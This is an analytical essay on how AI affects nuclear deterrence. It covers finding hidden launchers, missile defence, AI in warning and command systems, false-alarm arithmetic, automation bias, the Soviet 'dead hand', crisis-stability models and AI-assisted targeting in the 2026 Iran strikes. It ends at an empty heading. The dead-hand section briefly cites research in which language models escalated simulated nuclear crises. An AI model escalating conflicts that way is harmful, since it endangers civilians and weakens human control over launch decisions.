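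A navy can practise following one submarine, but it also cannot rehearse a simultaneous strike on every submarine, launcher and silo. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that claim enough to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only nuclear power after 1945, partly for political and ethical reasons.

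Some strategists think destroying most of an enemy's nuclear weapons is worthwhile even if some survive, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says this approach, called "damage limitation", has long been US policy. Many academics reply that even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. A 95% chance of destroying each target would be far too low for a leader who refuses to lose any city, but it might tempt one who already expects a nuclear war.

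The most important disagreement is probably about time. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI progressed faster than a rival could adapt. These could create pressure to strike before they closed. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors across the ocean and could start building decoys. They might not notice better software that found their launchers in data the attacker already had. Such software would give the defender less warning, but it could find only what existing sensors can detect, which is still very little for submarines in the deep ocean.

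In the meantime, states can reduce the danger by assuming that rivals have better software than they admit. Dispersing more launchers or building decoys costs money, and driving launchers faster causes accidents, but none of these measures requires a state to know exactly what its rival can see. The satellites that make these precautions necessary can also help verify compliance with arms-control treaties.

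### Missile defence and cyberattack

An attacker with good missile defences would not need a perfect strike, but the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each missile would stop it 96% of the time if the failures were independent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles, so a single surviving submarine could overwhelm them.

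AI may help distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. Pimpale envisages thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit for a reliable defence. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a constellation of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its satellites would need constant replacement as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. They could also send nuclear weapons by underwater drone, which space-based interceptors could not stop.

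A cyberattack could delay retaliation by disrupting warnings or orders. AI is already good at finding software flaws, so this may be where it helps an attacker most. But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair the flaws, and an attacker who tests malicious code on a real nuclear network risks discovery. Retaliation may also not require a working network. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation by some minutes than to disarm a rival by itself.

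### Whose weapons are most exposed

States with few weapons, noisy submarines or little space to hide are in the most danger. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen.

North Korea's nuclear forces are probably among the most exposed, because the country is small and its rivals can concentrate their satellites on it. For years it could deploy only as many long-range mobile missiles as it had large logging trucks from China to carry them. It can now build its own launchers, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*. Each additional launcher, real or fake, makes a strike less likely to destroy every real one.

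China is much less exposed than it was when Li studied its 20 or so mobile missiles. Erickson (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 operational warheads and reports that its submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3 missile. Those submarines are noisier than Russia's, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer said in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. Russia has a large and varied arsenal and can hide submarines under Arctic ice. But it has little domestic AI industry, so it may fall behind in both searching and deception.

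The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, but its submarines usually have more ocean to hide in than China's or Russia's. Britain's missile submarines also use the open ocean, but normally only one is on patrol. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying that submarine, and the ability to hit the others in port, would have a 95% chance of disarming Britain. Britain is protected almost entirely by how hard that submarine is to find, while the larger powers are also protected by the number of weapons an attacker would have to find.

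## AI in nuclear warning and command

A state whose silos or airfields might not survive a first strike needs to learn of the attack while it can still launch. Providing that warning is one job of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *On the Precipice*, a report on modernising the American system, Hays (2026) explains that NC3 must ensure both that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can use them without that order. AI that speeds up the response could help with the first requirement at the expense of the second.

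### From the sensor to the launch order

In a large attack on the United States, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the missiles' engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later in their flight. The system is supposed to rely on at least two independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one does not look like an attack.
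2. **Assessment.** Officers compare the data in a series of conference calls that bring in more and more senior people. An intercontinental missile leaves 15 to 30 minutes for everything, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few minutes.
3. **Decision.** Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the president chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card.
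4. **Transmission.** The Pentagon's command centre sends the order as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite links. Aircraft with long trailing antennas transmit it at very low frequencies, which reach submarines under water.
5. **Execution.** Crews check the message against sealed codes, and at least two people have to act together. Most weapons also have electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code.

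Computers have done part of the work of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the United States built a network of them to process radar data on approaching bombers. By the 1970s, US warning satellites used software to separate the heat of a missile from the background. Machine learning is now entering the early steps of warning and command, along with some supporting functions.

| Function | What AI does or could do | Status in the United States |
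|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell missiles from other objects, notice faulty sensors | In development |
| Combining data | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture | Pentagon invited proposals in September 2026 |
| Planning and advice | Generate options, model an enemy's reaction | Some use in planning, none announced in the president's decision |
| Communications | Route messages around jamming | Research |
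| Cyber defence | Find and stop intruders | Under way |
| Launch order and execution | Decide or fire without a person | Ruled out by policy |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile, which should reduce false tracks. Other programs could detect odd patterns in a sensor's readings and alert operators that the sensor is probably broken. This would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

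Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the more ambitious September request is for software that combines video, satellite images, radar and classified reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst or directly into an "automated" workflow. The request covers space and missile threats in general, not specifically nuclear warning, but some sensors serve both purposes.

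Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces. He told DefenseScoop that AI is helping his staff speed up their decision cycles, according to a Spanish version of the interview, Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. The interview was mostly about planning and logistics. STRATCOM is also inviting companies and universities to work on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) technology through an "innovation alliance", according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

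Even so, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on it, for example in NC3 cybersecurity, but was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Hays found in January that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at critical decision points in NC3. STRATCOM has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

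That promise still allows extensive use of AI. A general who reads a program's confidence score to the president counts as a human in the loop, even if he doesn't know how the program produced it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argues that AI in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations can shape what leaders believe about a threat without being part of the command system. The main concern in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is "left of launch" operations, in which the military tries to predict an enemy's launch and disrupt it beforehand. In that case, AI could influence the decision to act before any warning satellite had detected a missile.

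Much less is publicly known about the plans of Russia and China, the two countries the United States is most likely to face in a crisis, than about American plans. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a large nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Neither is evidence that Russia uses AI to interpret warnings. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center cites an analysis of how China uses AI to manage warships, but this is weak evidence about China's nuclear command.

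### The Moon over Norway and the five missiles

On 5 October 1960, a new radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command, NORAD, of a Soviet missile attack with a probability of 99.9%. The station had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts the incident in the journal *Survival*. According to RTVI's summary of his article, the station explained the mistake before NORAD had informed the president.

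A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, much longer than an echo from any missile, and nobody had set up the computer to handle such a late echo. People also had information that the computer lacked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack on the United States that day seem unlikely.

The 99.9% figure was wrong, and the reason matters for the alerts the Pentagon now wants. A high confidence score can show that a signal closely matches a program's model of a missile while giving little evidence that an attack is under way. Unless the score accounts for how rare attacks are and for faults the program's designers never imagined, an officer should not read it as the probability of an attack.

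The second, more dangerous alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations between Moscow and Washington were very tense. Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, heard a siren and saw a large red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike". According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), he later said the system gave its warning the highest level of confidence. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and he correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

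Nobody can know whether Petrov's superiors would have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning, since they might have had doubts of their own, but Orlando writes that they almost certainly would have. Petrov clearly removed a serious risk by departing from the procedure. In terms of the odds formula, his argument was that a fault could plausibly produce a warning of five missiles, while a nuclear war was very unlikely to begin with so few. Someone could program a computer to treat a warning of such a small attack as a probable false alarm, but only after thinking of that rule. The rule would also be less safe today if a government believed that its rival might fire a few nuclear weapons to make a point.

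These two cases do not show that people are generally better than machines at recognising attacks. Stories about people who corrected a computer are famous partly because they ended well. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it as climbing. Hays cites the incident as a warning against haste, but it also shows that frightened people can misread accurate data.

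### Why most warnings would be false

Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm in ten years, and that a state can expect one real nuclear attack in a thousand years. The numbers are invented, but the second is not especially optimistic. If the system detects every real attack, it gives 0.001 real alarms and 0.1 false ones a year, so the share that are real is:

*0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) = about 1%*

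If AI cuts false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred, the share of alarms that are real rises to about 9%. Most alarms would still be false, even though the system would be very reliable by ordinary standards.

The result depends heavily on the political situation. In the last column of the following table, the risk of attack is a hundred times higher, or about 0.4% during a two-week crisis.

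| False alarms | Share of alarms that are real in peacetime | Share in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 1% | 50% |
| One in 100 years | 9% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 99% |

The same sensor signal can therefore warrant very different reactions. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. The table shows how much that context matters. The table is based on the assumption that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, which is doubtful because rivals then move their forces and may interfere with each other's satellites.

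A warning system with fewer false alarms could still lead to more mistaken wars, because people may become less careful. With the original system, a state would have 100 false alarms in a thousand years. If people acted on 1% of them, one would lead to mistaken retaliation. The improved system would produce only ten false alarms, but if people trusted it so much that they acted on 20% of them, two would lead to mistaken retaliation. The improvement reduces mistaken retaliation only if the share of false alarms people act on rises less than tenfold. Some extra trust would be reasonable, because each alarm is nine times as likely to be real as before.

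### Training a program on an attack that never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and there are none of a nuclear missile attack. The political scientist Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, which makes accidents more likely. The software would learn what its designers think an attack looks like. An enemy who attacked in a different way, or who knew how the simulation worked, could fool it.

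The shortage of data is less serious for detecting a missile than for judging whether its launch is part of a nuclear first strike. States have recorded many missile tests, space launches and, recently, missile strikes in conventional wars. Agahi describes how a program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. There should be enough data to teach it to tell a missile from sunlight on a cloud. But nobody can supply data on how a nuclear first strike differs from a test, a conventional strike or a satellite launch when tensions are high.

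Testing is hard for the same reason. If a system runs for *T* years without a false alarm, its true rate could still be as high as about *3 ÷ T* per year (at the usual 95% confidence level). To show that false alarms happen less than once in a hundred years, engineers would need about 300 years without one. They can shorten this by running new software on old recordings from many sensors, but those recordings do not contain the faults of new satellites. Hays adds that the military has certified its existing warning satellites for nuclear use, but many of the newer, cheaper sensors that could feed AI programs are not certified.

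### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. In an older laboratory experiment that Horowitz describes, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor instruments. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse than those who had none. They missed events when the aid did not report them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. In a warning centre, the first error would mean overlooking an attack and the second believing a false alarm.

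In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military work, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

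These were ordinary citizens, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on the subject from a military population, and suggests that training can help. It also warns of another danger, which is that senior commanders may field a flawed system whatever its operators think of it.

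The conditions in both experiments were very different from those Petrov faced. Someone identifying aircraft in an experiment can look at the picture and form an opinion, but a warning officer may have only the output of other machines to look at. The officer also has only minutes to decide, and believes that millions of people may die if he gets it wrong.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz uses this research to argue that the risk from AI changes as the technology matures. At first people expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. After some accidents they trust it less than it deserves, even though it is improving. With experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do.

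Horowitz's example of excessive trust is from the Iraq war in 2003, when American crews relied on the Patriot missile system after it misidentified aircraft, and fired on their own side. His example of too little trust is from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In nuclear warning, too much trust could lead an officer to believe a false alarm, and too little could lead him to ignore software that would have exposed one. Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust may be useful here, to guard against automation bias.

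The theory explains why better technology might increase the danger for a while and reduce it later. Its last stage is less convincing for nuclear warning. Pilots learn how far to trust an autopilot because they use it every day and soon notice its errors. An officer whose system gives one false alarm in ten years may see only two or three in a whole career, and will almost certainly never see a real attack. Horowitz expects education and everyday familiarity with AI to help, but using chatbots may not teach anybody much about a missile-warning program. Realistic exercises with deliberate errors would probably be more useful.

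Horowitz also argues that a state's willingness to automate depends on its confidence that it can retaliate. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait for better information and has little reason to hand decisions to an unreliable program. One that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more to gain from speed. North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia would therefore be more tempted to automate than the United States. In 2016, when the US Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board, particularly because of the nuclear mission.

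Autocrats may have another motive for automating nuclear launch. A ruler who fears that his police will not fire on a crowd may also fear that his officers will refuse to launch, and a machine would remove that risk. It would also remove the chance that an officer will recognize a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence yet to test these predictions. Even a worried government might have good reason to hold back, since armed forces want weapons that work and leaders usually want to keep control of escalation. Good software could also give leaders a little more time to think by recognising an attack sooner.

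### Perimeter

The best-known attempt to automate retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". The Soviet Union mainly feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order. It was less worried about losing all its nuclear weapons, because it had thousands. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the surviving weapons would still be used.

Accounts disagree about how much it left to people:

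- **Human launch.** According to most accounts, Horowitz writes, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and fire special rockets that broadcast the order. A War on the Rocks article similarly says that authority would go to a lower-level official who operated the system.
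- **Automatic launch.** Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles once its sensors detected the flashes and radioactivity of nuclear explosions.
- **No deployment.** Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green report that some former Soviet officials say the country studied and possibly developed such a system but never put it into service. Other former officers told interviewers that commanders would have switched it on only in a crisis.

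In the first version, a machine decides who may give the order, but a person in a bunker can still refuse, whereas in the second nobody can. There is fairly good evidence that some working system exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither statement settles whether a person makes the final decision. None of these versions needs AI, since a few sensors and if-then rules would be enough.

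### Should the United States build a dead hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI, or a "dead hand". In their article, which also appears as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they worry about "attack-time compression", in which faster and stealthier weapons leave the president less time to respond after an attack is detected. Orlando, who opposes the idea, puts the decision time in the worst cases at three minutes, and agrees that certainty is the main attraction of a dead hand. An enemy gains nothing by killing a country's leaders if retaliation follows even when all of them are dead.

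Most reactions to the article were critical. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that the original article's title was deliberately provocative and that the piece was meant to draw attention to NC3. But five years later, he and McGiffin renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They cited China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats, and wrote that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president decide in time.

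Orlando replies that doubt, fear and hesitation have kept deterrence safe. He argues that a program can fail in a situation slightly different from those it was built for, and may be unable to explain or correct its mistake. He also cites research in which language models escalated simulated crises. He accepts AI for analysing data and making systems more reliable, but not for deciding whether to launch. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, even the speaker who argued for using AI across almost all of NC3 made an exception for automated weapons release.

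The system's risks depend largely on what would trigger it. If it launched on a warning alone, every false alarm would start a nuclear war. If false alarms occurred once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in a decade would be 63%. If they became ten times rarer, the chance would still be about 10%, which no benefit to deterrence could plausibly justify. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory would be much safer, because sources of false alarms such as the Moon do not produce flashes, shock waves and radioactivity. It might also reduce the danger from false alarms, since a president who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it could still respond to the wrong enemy or to a terrorist's bomb, and it would not save silo-based missiles that had to be launched before the enemy's warheads arrived.

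The United States can get the same assurance more safely by keeping submarines at sea, adding command posts and communication links, and deciding in advance who takes over if the president dies. Britain's sealed letters provide it without any automation. These measures don't give a president more time to launch the silo-based missiles before they are hit, but they make it less important to launch them in time.

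Orlando concedes that a dead hand might deter attackers. If they suspect that a machine will retaliate without conscience or hesitation, he writes, they are less likely to attack, much as they might avoid provoking a madman. This seems to conflict with his conclusion that automated decisions would not make nuclear states more secure. The two claims may be compatible, because deterrence requires only that attackers suspect the machine exists, while the risk of an accident comes from building it. A government could therefore get some of the benefit by being vague about whether it has such a machine, although the bluff might persuade a rival to build a real one.

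The War on the Rocks article on Perimeter points out that a state might use an automated system to back aggressive threats as well as to deter an attack. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small territory is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. It becomes easier to believe if the leader seems to have given up the power to stop the system.

Survey experiments in Britain support this. Members of Parliament and two samples of the public considered a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Nuclear threats that relied on an automated launch system could seem more credible to them than other nuclear threats and make them more willing to back down. Survey respondents are not under attack, and a real government would want proof that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off. But if the result holds outside surveys, a reckless leader has a reason to automate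 that is unrelated to short warning times and that a secure second-strike force would not remove.

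## How AI could make a crisis more or less stable

Even a cautious government could start a nuclear war if it feared that its rival was about to strike and that waiting would be worse. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compares this to a homeowner with a gun meeting an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

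### When striking first seems cheaper than waiting

Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, *F* if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. If it expects an attack with probability *q*, waiting costs it 100 × *q* on average. Striking first is therefore cheaper when:

*q > F ÷ 100*

If the rival can retaliate whatever happens, *F* is close to 100. If *F* is 95, striking is better than waiting only if the state is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If the state could destroy or block most of the retaliation, *F* might fall to 40, and striking would be better at any probability above 40%. Ellsberg (1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

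Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose *F* is 40 for both states, and each has a 10% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as ambition or an accident. Each also becomes 0.8 percentage points more likely to attack for every point of risk it sees in the other. After one round of this reasoning, the chance is 10 + (0.8 × 10) = 18%, then 24%, then 30%. In the seventh round it passes 40%, and both states now have a reason to strike deliberately, although only their fear has changed. If each added only 0.5 points, the chance would level off at 20%, below the threshold.

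Schelling found that this spiral does not occur between two calculating players who know everything about each other's situation. Either the original danger is already high enough to make one of them attack, or both can see that it isn't and have nothing more to fear. The spiral requires nervousness or an imperfect warning system. A state that fears an attack will lower its alarm threshold to avoid missing one, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

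The model gives a state only two choices, an all-out strike or waiting, although a real government could also negotiate, make a limited attack, or wait another hour for better information. It also treats *F* as a known average. An *F* of 40 might mean a 60% chance of escaping retaliation and a 40% chance of losing everything, and few leaders would accept that gamble on the basis of a formula. Ellsberg recommended his framework as a way to raise useful questions rather than to provide answers.

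### Believing that one's weapons are exposed

This calculation depends on what leaders believe, so AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if it never finds a submarine. A government that overrates its own search software may think *F* is 40 when it is really 95. A government that overrates its rival's software will expect an attack and may put its forces on hair-trigger alert. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, considers widespread AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising for this reason, according to The New Republic.

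Such a belief is hard to correct. If the United States told China exactly what its software cannot detect, it would also be telling China where to hide. Some of the fear is also justified. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* simulates an American strike with submarine-launched warheads and concludes that China should not currently expect any of its missile silos to survive. An attacker can locate those silos without AI.

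AI can also raise *q* directly by producing false evidence of an attack. In 2023 a deepfake, a convincing fake recording made with AI, appeared to show Vladimir Putin announcing a full mobilisation. According to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that a first strike is coming. A video alone is unlikely to convince a government with working satellites and a telephone line to its rival. It would be more dangerous if it appeared during a sensor fault, when officers are looking for a second source to confirm the warning.

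### Losing a conventional war too quickly

Armies want AI partly because it lets them act faster than their opponents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how this speed could make a state's leaders fear losing a conventional war before they had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

Ellsberg's framework shows when this fear matters most. A state that is losing a conventional war suffers harm even if nobody uses nuclear weapons. If that harm is 20, waiting leads to a harm of 20 without a nuclear attack and 100 with one, so the threshold becomes (*F* − 20) ÷ 80. It falls from 40% to 25% when *F* is 40, but only from 95% to 94% when *F* is 95. A quick conventional defeat is therefore much more likely to provoke a nuclear first strike if the loser thinks it could weaken the retaliation.

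Horowitz raises the concern that a faster conventional defeat could undermine nuclear deterrence, but replies that it need not, because nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat. He makes an exception for states whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. An attacker might destroy a radar to protect its bombers, and the defender might conclude that the attacker was blinding it before a nuclear strike. AI that picks targets by their value in the conventional war could select such a radar unless someone has specified which radars also serve nuclear forces.

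### Attacking missiles before they launch

"Left of launch" operations include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo between the US Army and Navy chiefs, and reports that the approach worked against North Korean missile tests under President Obama. In 2019, a Trump administration review made attacks on missiles part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and the protection of possible targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the US description of it as defensive.

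Such attacks depend on predicting a launch. Rhombus Power, a company that sells AI predictions to the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were correct. This 78% accuracy covers all kinds of events, so it is a poor guide to how well the software would predict a nuclear attack. If warnings of an imminent nuclear attack were right 78% of the time, a state with *F* at 40 would do better to strike, while one with *F* at 95 would do better to wait. More than one in five strikes based on such warnings would hit a country that had not been about to attack.

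A government may see an attack on a few launchers as a much smaller step than a nuclear first strike. But the country under attack cannot be sure that the attack will stop there, and if it expects to lose its missiles on the ground, it has a reason to fire them sooner. Discovering malicious code in its command network could have the same effect.

### What frightened states may do

**Launch on warning** means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. It keeps the attacker from destroying missiles in their silos, which raises the attacker's *F*, and a state that already has missiles and sensors can adopt it quickly. But a false alarm can start a war, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The rival is less tempted to attack deliberately but has more reason to fear a mistaken launch.

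**Delegated launch authority** lets commanders retaliate if an attack kills their leaders, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Jordan Schneider asks how far down the authority should go, to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. If 20 commanders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of launching without good reason, the combined risk would be about 2% a year. A government can reduce this risk by passing on the authority only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, rather than at the start of a crisis.

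Dispersing nuclear forces makes retaliation more certain, but a state might also send submarines to sea and launchers into the forest before attacking. With AI, a rival could notice the movement sooner but have less time to learn the reason for it. States can avoid this signal by keeping part of their forces dispersed all the time. Ellsberg favoured submarines and hardened or mobile missiles because they protect a state's ability to retaliate without adding much to its ability to strike first.

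**Larger arsenals** can also make a crisis more stable, which is why Schelling warned that limiting the number of missiles might make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each attacking warhead has a 50% chance of destroying one missile, and the defender needs 50 surviving missiles to deter an attack.

| Defender's missiles | Warheads aimed at each | Warheads needed to leave only 50 |
|---|---|---|
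| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 |

If both sides had 100 missiles with one warhead each, either could reduce the other to 50 missiles. With 400 each, neither could reduce the other that far. But if better targeting raised the attacker's success rate to 90%, 400 warheads would leave only 40 of the 400 missiles, so the larger arsenal would no longer keep the other side above 50. Adding missiles that are easy to destroy can make a crisis less stable. Ellsberg gave the example of a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have been useful in a first strike but unlikely to survive one, so they would have given the Soviet Union more reason to expect an attack and less reason to wait for it.

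### How better information could calm a crisis

The same technology could slow the spiral. Better sensors and software can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, so a government's fear of attack need not increase the danger to its rival as much. In the earlier example, cutting each state's reaction from 0.8 to 0.5 points kept the chance of attack below the threshold.

Earlier detection also gives commanders more time to think, but they may use it to act sooner instead. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Cooper values this speed because it lets his forces act before the enemy can react. In a nuclear crisis, a government could choose to use the saved minutes either to check a warning or to launch sooner.

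AI can also show a government that its rival is not preparing an attack. Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, was harmless. This is the company's own account of its product, but the mechanism is plausible. However, a reassuring image of launchers parked in their garages is also useful to a government that wants to destroy them.

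Schelling concludes that a state can gain from improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A nuclear state could similarly give its rival recordings of known sensor faults to train the rival's software to recognise them. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argues that such cooperation is compatible with a national military policy.

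### The strikes on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how AI can help a military find targets. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit and weapons to use against a target. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post, adds that the system proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, and analysed the results of strikes.

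The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After 38 days, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

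The attackers did much less well against Iran's missiles, which are the closest parallel to a hidden nuclear force. In early May, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). At many sites the Americans had only sealed the tunnel entrances, because they were saving scarce bunker-busting bombs, and Iran dug the entrances out. At the same rate of loss, a nuclear state with 50 mobile launchers would have 35 left.

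Even the successes would be hard to repeat against a nuclear power:

- **Time.** The attackers could return for weeks and correct their mistakes. A disarming nuclear strike allows no second attempt.
- **Access.** In the war of June 2025, Iran's air defences were so weak that Israeli aircraft could hit launchers as they left their tunnels, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Russia and China could make such flights far more dangerous.
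- **The price of failure.** Iran's surviving missiles carried conventional warheads. The United States and Israel could accept a much worse result than they could have if each missile had been able to destroy a city.

But Iran's surviving missiles are also weak evidence that a nuclear state's weapons would survive. An attacker willing to use nuclear warheads would have many ways to destroy a tunnel. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many of its launchers were dispersed and camouflaged when the attacks began, so it is hard to say how well hiding them worked. It still advises North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, to protect its mobile missiles better.

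Fast targeting did not prevent familiar kinds of mistakes either. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports that intelligence maps did not show it had become a school, according to a preliminary military assessment. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

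For nuclear deterrence, the most worrying part of the war may be how badly leaders misjudged the damage. On 9 March President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". In November, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, some of them assembled since the strikes. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* that such estimates can be very uncertain even with all the classified information. A president who was equally wrong about a nuclear rival's surviving weapons would greatly underestimate *F*. The rival, having watched an enemy kill Iran's leader within a day, might make the opposite mistake and delegate launch authority to survive an attack that was not coming.

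## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

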